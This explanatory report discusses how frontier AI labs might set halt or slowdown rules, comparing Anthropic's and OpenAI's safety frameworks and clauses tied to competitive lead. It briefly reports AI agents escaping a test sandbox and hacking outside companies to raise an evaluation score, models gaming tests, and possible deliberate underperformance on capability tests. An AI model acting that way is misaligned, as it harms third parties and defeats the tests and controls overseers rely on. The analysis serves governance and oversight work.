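# Decision rules for when a frontier AI lab should halt or slow down, and who sets the threshold

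## What a rule for slowing down has to specify

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the American labs mentioned most often in debates about slowing down, and during 2026 senior people at all four signed a statement that the world may need a way to slow down. Very few of them offered a decision rule, which would specify in advance what would trigger a slowdown, what labs would then have to do, who would decide and when the slowdown would end.

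People in this debate use "halt" and "slow down" loosely. Halting means stopping a defined activity until some condition holds. The activity can be quite narrow. For example, a lab can halt the release of a model while its own engineers keep using it, or halt the training of a new model while still selling the old one. Slowing down means making capabilities advance less quickly than they otherwise would. A halt does not always slow progress, since a lab that stops training for two weeks and uses the time to prepare the next run may lose hardly any time.

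Pacing means deliberately setting how fast the frontier as a whole advances, but people who favor it can disagree about whether it includes stopping training. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on all improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

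### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Labs now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Lines of code are a crude measure of progress, so the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

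Recursive self-improvement means AI models building better AI models. People use the term for different degrees of this, from routine help with code to full automation. In June 2026 Anthropic reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and said that no such system existed yet. By September Amodei was using it for AI's growing part in building the next generation, and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. A rule telling labs to stop "when recursive self-improvement begins" would have taken effect under the September usage but not the June one.

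On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe.

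A week later 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to buy time. But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing together do not exist. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Anthropic had already called for a verifiable global pause mechanism in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

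The July letter requests only the tools for slowing down. It doesn't specify what measurement would trigger a slowdown, how large the slowdown would be, who would decide or when it would end. Those omissions probably helped it gather signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, observed that the drafters separated groundwork from action, so people could sign even if they thought there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

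### The five parts of a decision rule

A rule for slowing down has to specify five things: the quantity measured, the threshold (the level that triggers action), the required response, who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and the condition for resuming. The following example uses an invented lab, Northgate, with an invented rule and numbers that only illustrate the structure.

1. Quantity: every month, testers give Northgate's newest internal model the same 100 research tasks, each about a week's work for a skilled engineer, and count how many it completes without help.
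2. Threshold: 60 tasks.
3. Response: within two days, Northgate stops using that model, and any stronger one, to build new models. Customers keep the products they already have.
4. Decider: an outside testing body runs the test and declares the result, and Northgate cannot overrule it.
5. Condition for resuming: Northgate's monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 staged attempts by the model to sabotage an experiment.

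If the rule specifies all five, an outsider who has seen the score can predict what Northgate will do. If any is missing, someone, usually at the company, can choose how to respond.

If Northgate's rule left out the 100 tasks and said only that the lab must stop when its models do "60% of its research", it would be unclear what the 60% measures. Measured by lines of code, Anthropic had passed that mark by May 2026. The METR assessment shows how much the answer can vary even for one company. Lorica notes that the estimate of "roughly twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once the analysis includes models from other labs.

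Those figures all concern the overall pace of capabilities. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubling of that pace would imply for the speed-up of human researchers. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the growth, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement, which gives four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries go first, Cotra's tentative guess for the present is higher, about ten, and Anthropic staff informally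 put their own speed-up at about twelve. The same lab in the same month can thus be twice as fast on one measure and ten times as fast on the other, so it would pass a threshold of five on only one of them.

A rule can set its threshold on something easy to count, such as training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some very large models may be harmless.

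Suppose instead that Northgate's rule specifies the tasks but not the number 60. The company has promised to stop if the score is "too high", and its managers will learn the score before they have to say what "too high" means. Even a numerical threshold leaves room for discretion if the rule doesn't say how to treat uncertainty. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR derived 1.97 from one of the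 company's indicators. For a threshold of two to work, its drafters have to decide in advance whether an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error counts.

A rule that doesn't require a specific response only warns that the threshold has been crossed. If Northgate's model completes 64 tasks and the testers announce it, the company could publish a report, add some monitoring, or delay a release that was already running late, and management could call any of these a response. Which activity the rule halts matters as much as how strict it is. Halting release costs a lab revenue but lets its research continue, while halting internal use slows research and leaves most revenue intact. The worry about recursive self-improvement concerns what models do inside a lab before release, so halting release alone would do little to address it.

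If the rule names no decider, the company decides by default, because it holds the data. The same wording of Anthropic's threshold could have taken effect in July or in November, depending on who decided. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Cotra concluded from the public evidence that the company had crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own determination on November 10 and based it on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

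Naming an outsider does not fully solve this, because the outsider needs evidence and the public needs a way to check the outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The AI Futures Project separates three questions: on whose authority the rule operates, who audits, and what the auditor can see, from public documents up to a permanent place inside the company.

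The condition for resuming is the easiest part to forget. Without it, Northgate would stop with no agreed way to start again, and the halt would last until whoever controls it lost patience. The best-known call for a pause had this gap. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signers wanted labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on finished protocols or on any test result, so a lab could have waited six months, changed nothing and resumed training. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper proposing that labs stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests. Amodei thinks a pause made little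 sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for labs to learn much from the extra time.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Each of the five parts can be more or less exact, and lawyers have terms for the difference. A rule, in this narrower sense, fixes a level beforehand, so applying it takes little more than measurement. For example, the AI Futures Project offers a rule that labs may use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A standard, such as "No lab may train a model that poses unacceptable risk", describes what to avoid and leaves somebody to judge each case. Open discretion has no level and no test. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted by Axios, but he did not specify when or by how much.

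Standards are easy to agree on. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an expert survey in which 93% of 51 respondents thought labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Nearly everyone can accept that statement because each reader interprets "sufficiently" differently.

Adding a number to a standard does not necessarily make it a rule. The AI Futures Project also suggests, as one possibility, limiting existential risk (human extinction or permanent disempowerment) to less than 1% per company per month. No instrument measures that risk, so assessors would still have to estimate it, and two careful assessors could differ by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if governments could run it well, because it limits the danger directly. But it concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgment was biased. The nine-month limit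 is far easier to check, though a model's age is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

One weakness of fixed rules is that labs can prepare for the test. A company that wanted to keep its models under Northgate's threshold of 60 tasks could train them to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by using automated auditors to search the lab's research for signs of such training.

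### Voluntary promises and binding duties

A rule can be exact without being enforceable. A voluntary promise can contain all five parts, including numbers, and still last only as long as the company wants it to. Northgate's managers could raise the threshold a week before their model reached it and lose only some reputation. A binding duty comes from a law or a contract, and somebody outside the company can punish a breach. Amodei proposes one measure in both voluntary and binding forms, committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company and calling on governments to require the same of its competitors.

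Even a binding duty can leave the threshold to the company. A statute could require every frontier lab to publish a test score at which it will stop training, and heavily fine any lab that trains past its published score. If Northgate publishes 60 out of 100 and a competitor publishes 95, both comply. If Northgate's model then reaches 58 and the company raises its published score to 75, it still complies. A court could fine either lab for training past its published score, but could not rule that the competitor's 95 is too high. To take that choice away from the labs, the legislature would have to write the number into the statute, or give some other body the power to set it and to refuse a change.

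## When companies' own safety frameworks say they will stop

Many frontier labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, what they do when they find them, and the conditions under which they would hold back a model. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Companies write these frameworks themselves and mostly follow them by choice, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legally required.

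### How an if-then commitment works

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists them among the practical ways to reduce severe failures.

The company first describes a capability it considers dangerous. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company must have a matching safeguard in place, and it stops only if that safeguard isn't ready. Examples of safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

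*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form of this commitment, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. Once the risk measure reaches its threshold, the company must pause development or deployment until the control measure reaches its own threshold. Suppose Northgate, the invented lab, finds that its new model answers 40 of 50 test questions about dangerous biology. Its framework requires a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 such questions once the model answers more than 30. If the filter blocks only 90, Northgate has to pause. It could avoid the pause by raising the risk threshold of 30 or lowering the control threshold of 99, so an outsider has to watch both.

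A model can therefore cross a danger threshold without any halt, and several have. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released the models anyway with additional safeguards. An if-then commitment should work this way if the safeguards are good enough. But if the test misses the capability, the commitment fails without anyone noticing, and the same report finds that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the test.

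### The current clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI

The halt clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* address each of the five parts of a decision rule, but leave much to judgment.

| Part of the rule | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 15, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | How far AI can replace the company's researchers, or how fast AI capabilities improve | How capable a model is in a dangerous field, such as cybersecurity |
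| Threshold | Full replacement at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI; in either case, a condition about competitors must also hold | "High" for release, "Critical" for development |
| Response | Delay development and deployment "as needed" | No release at High without safeguards; at Critical, no development without them either |
| Decider | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal group |
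| Condition for resuming | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, protection that matches competitors', or loss of the company's lead, depending on the clause | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |

Anthropic's two delay clauses cover only what its policy calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger a delay under either clause. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards for such a model at least as strong as they are now, and says it expects them to be sufficient but cannot guarantee it.

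In November 2026, Anthropic made a forward-looking determination that it had met the research threshold, but this did not trigger an automatic halt. At this threshold, the policy commits the company to pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, systematically test its models' alignment, and produce reports that an outside expert reviews. A delay would also require evidence about competitors. Zinner notes that Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" in the filing that disclosed the determination. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

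Anthropic can still pause in other cases, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But an outsider can't predict from that wording when it would pause.

OpenAI's Critical clause covers models the company does not plan to release, so it addresses some of the danger that arises inside a lab. The clause first became relevant on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI was ready to designate Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

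OpenAI acted after the August 7 finding, before the September result. It required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools and slowed some of its training. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the framework, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra. The paper concludes that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

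### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, made a much broader promise. It set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the protections that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on whether other developers did the same.

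Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but made the measurements behind it less exact. The first version required Anthropic to run tests specified in advance every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous capability. Version 2.0 replaced the specified tests with a written case that the model was far enough from the threshold, lengthened the interval to six months, and dropped the numerical buffer. By then Anthropic had found that it had not followed every detail of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" and a better way of tracking compliance.

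In March 2025, version 2.1 also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had built models at the current one. The thresholds were becoming harder to apply, too. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

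Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. It now promises to pause only under conditions that depend on competitors. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, grades itself against them, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It calls the goals public targets, not "hard commitments".

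Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

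In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people had too easily come to believe that the company was binding itself.

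Critics see a danger in companies judging their own risk by that of others. Stelling and colleagues, writing two months before the rewrite, warned that several companies already did so and that it could weaken standards across the industry. If Northgate drops a safeguard because a rival has none, and a third lab then points to Northgate, each can argue that it adds little to the existing risk, while the total keeps rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the company will not pace the frontier on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

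Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause by one company while its rivals catch up than against a short one. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 without waiting for a promise from its competitors. Karnofsky is right that the old policy never legally bound Anthropic. Whatever force it had came from Anthropic having to explain itself in public if it broke or withdrew a clear promise. Under version 3, Anthropic could continue training a dangerous model in most circumstances without breaking any promise to pause.

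### Who judges whether a safeguard is good enough

OpenAI firmly commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. But the clause doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient, so OpenAI can decide for itself when it has met the commitment.

Suppose that in testing, OpenAI's safeguards cut the number of successful attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack from 900 in 1,000 to ten. The company could reasonably say that it has reduced the risk by almost 99% and may release the model. A critic could just as reasonably say that a determined attacker will try a hundred times. Both are applying the same clause. If it instead allowed at most one success in 1,000 attempts by an outside team, they would at least agree on whether the model had passed.

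OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current text, promised stronger requirements for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a project that monitors the labs' safety practices, found the new version better organized and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

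Anthropic's "strong argument" that risk is contained raises the same problem. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

With wording this open, much depends on who applies it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. It is less clear who now does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains.

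At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, normally learn of the decision afterward. The company needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no veto. They have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may appear after the company has acted.

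The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The trust is also only a partial check, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule it if the employees support them.

Anthropic has used this power on the research threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers. In April 2026, version 3.1 adopted the first meaning, which makes the threshold much harder to reach. In the current text's example, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain in a year, together making training nine times more effective. Doubling the pace would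 require two years of such gains in one year, which is nine times nine, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the threshold again. Suppose progress would have halved because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This is a defensible reading of the danger, and Anthropic explained the change in its log, but the change came four months before the company determined that it had met the threshold. A company that can redefine its threshold while approaching it has a good deal of control over when the threshold takes effect.

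### How twelve frameworks scored

Companies commonly keep this control, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

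Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of impossible standards. On the criterion for putting development on hold, none of the twelve companies, which included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, scored above 50%. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

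The main weakness was how much discretion the companies kept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. A company that states no tolerance effectively sets one when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell if it later accepts more risk.

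Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment. They also assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, a company with a vague framework might still stop promptly in an emergency.

Some of the texts have also changed. Anthropic earned its top score for a version that it replaced in February 2026, and it has amended the replacement four times since. The new policy gives outside reviewers a larger role but makes a much narrower promise to pause, so the old score is weak evidence about the current halt clause. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced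 in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. As of late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this stricter condition. Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

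### Why companies want flexible wording

Companies have practical reasons for avoiding fixed tests and numbers. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or trigger a response too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also found that testing every three months led teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. In its experience, a fixed list of safeguards for future models is too rigid, because nobody yet knows which protections will work best.

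One of Anthropic's own early triggers supports the argument. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level did not justify them and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. The company had set the level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. If it had been unable to change the policy, it might have spent heavily on protections it didn't need, or stopped for no good reason.

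Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. But these arguments mainly concern which tests and safeguards to use. They don't show that the company should also choose the response or judge its own evidence. A framework could let testers update their questions every month and still require a halt when an independent body finds the safeguards inadequate. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the industry, writing that outside parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

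Companies can also write precise rules when a halt would be narrow and cause little disruption. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has a clear trigger, a deadline and a default of pausing when in doubt. But it applies to a single activity inside the company, where a mistaken pause does little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have left the threshold to their own judgment in the clauses that could halt the development of a whole model.

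## Rules that depend on a company's lead over its rivals

A company deciding whether to stop will usually want to know how far ahead of its rivals it is. The competitive margin of a company or country is its lead over its nearest rival, usually given in months. If Northgate's nearest rival will take until April to match what Northgate can do in January, Northgate's margin is three months. A lead condition is a clause that makes slowing down depend on the margin or on what rivals do. For example, it may require a company to slow only while it is ahead, or let the company relax its safeguards once a rival has released a model with weaker ones.

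An ordinary if-then commitment depends on the company's own model, which the company can test, but a lead condition also depends on the models of rivals, who have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

### What the companies have written

The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a rule for when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

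The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, but a change of belief is enough to end it. Suppose Anthropic hears rumors that a rival is four months away from a similar model. If it has not begun to delay, the rumors probably mean it lacks that evidence, so it need not begin. If it is already delaying, the same rumors may be enough to end the delay. In both cases, uncertainty makes it easier for Anthropic to continue development. Rivals also keep working during a delay, which shrinks the lead that required it.

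Another clause applies when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can. This duty disappears if even one of them can't make that argument. Neither clause covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or hard to assess, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in what is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

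In a close race, the policy mainly requires disclosure. If risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can check the reasoning, apart from any redacted parts, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop.

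OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a condition based on rivals' safeguards rather than on how many months ahead OpenAI is. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework focused on this provision.

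The conditions do restrain OpenAI, which could not relax its rules in secret without breaking its word, but they tie its minimum standard to the least careful rival. If OpenAI's filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose filter blocks 40, OpenAI could weaken its filter to block 50 and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent this. The provision also applies only when a rival releases a system, so a rival's reckless internal use of a model would not trigger it.

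In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made almost the opposite promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Its reason was that a race late in AGI's development might leave no time for safety precautions.

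The trigger includes a number, but the Charter doesn't name anyone to estimate it. If OpenAI's forecasters gave a rival a 45% chance of success and outside forecasters gave it 60%, the company could keep competing by relying on its own estimate. It could also keep competing by deciding that the rival was not value-aligned. Still, the promise would fit well with Anthropic's clause about being ahead, because a leader that slowed down for safety would lose much less of its lead if its closest follower stopped racing and came to help.

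It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the promise out and wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion is probably too strong. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025 require it to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In September the group asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to explain how it would keep it.

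One phrase in Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* works much like a rule about a company's lead, though the framework doesn't mention one. Meta undertook to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. On one reading, such a rule requires only the first company to reach a capability to stop. For example, Meta would have to stop if it built the only model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's would be just as dangerous but arguably no longer unique, so Meta could continue.

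This is partly reasonable, because a second model may add little to a danger that already exists. But if the rival later withdrew its model or fixed its safeguards, Meta's model would become the only source of the danger, possibly after thousands of people had downloaded it.

### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose Northgate's managers believe they lead their rivals by 4 months, and their safety team asks for a 6-week halt. If Northgate makes no progress during the halt and rivals continue at full speed, the lead falls to about 2.6 months. The managers have privately agreed on the smallest lead they will accept, so they agree to the halt if that minimum is 2 months but refuse if it is 3.

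Outsiders can't see the estimate or the floor. They hear only that Northgate "takes safety seriously but must consider the competitive situation", which it could say in either case. If Northgate refuses to halt, outsiders can't tell whether the managers have a high floor, think the lead is small, or never meant to halt. They also can't say that Northgate broke a rule, because the managers can later claim that an unwritten floor of 3 months was 2 or 4.

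How far a halt would set Northgate back is also uncertain. The calculation assumed that a six-week halt sets it back six weeks, but the setback depends on which work stops. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median estimate of only two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. If a halt set Northgate back three days, its lead would fall from 4 months to about 3.9, and even the managers with a floor of 3 months would agree to it.

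A lab can also use up some of its lead without halting anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Some of the computing power used for monitoring could otherwise have gone into research.

### Why leads are hard to measure

Companies may keep their best models secret, which can make a lead hard to measure. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Until then, a rival that compared only released products would have underestimated Anthropic's lead. A rival might also have had an equally strong model that it hadn't disclosed.

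Capabilities also don't fall on a single scale. An index combines many test results into one score, so its makers have to decide how much each test counts. If Northgate is better at programming and its rival is better at biology, those weights determine which company is ahead. Programming probably deserves more weight in a rule about automating AI research. A rule about biological weapons would need a different index, which might put a different company ahead.

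Converting a lead in points into months also requires an estimate of the rival's speed. Suppose Northgate is 6 points ahead on some index and its rival gains 1.5 points a month. The rival needs 4 months to reach Northgate's present level. If AI tools double the rival's pace to 3 points a month, it needs only 2 months, so Northgate's lead in months halves even though neither company's score has changed. Leads measured in months will therefore tend to shrink as AI speeds up research, which is also when a slowdown may matter most.

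Followers can also copy leaders, either by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, or by using published or stolen methods. If Northgate stops improving, its rival will soon have nothing new to copy and may slow down as well. The relevant measure for a halt is therefore how long the rival would take to catch up with a leader that stopped, which is different from how far behind it is today. Nobody can observe that catch-up time unless a leader stops.

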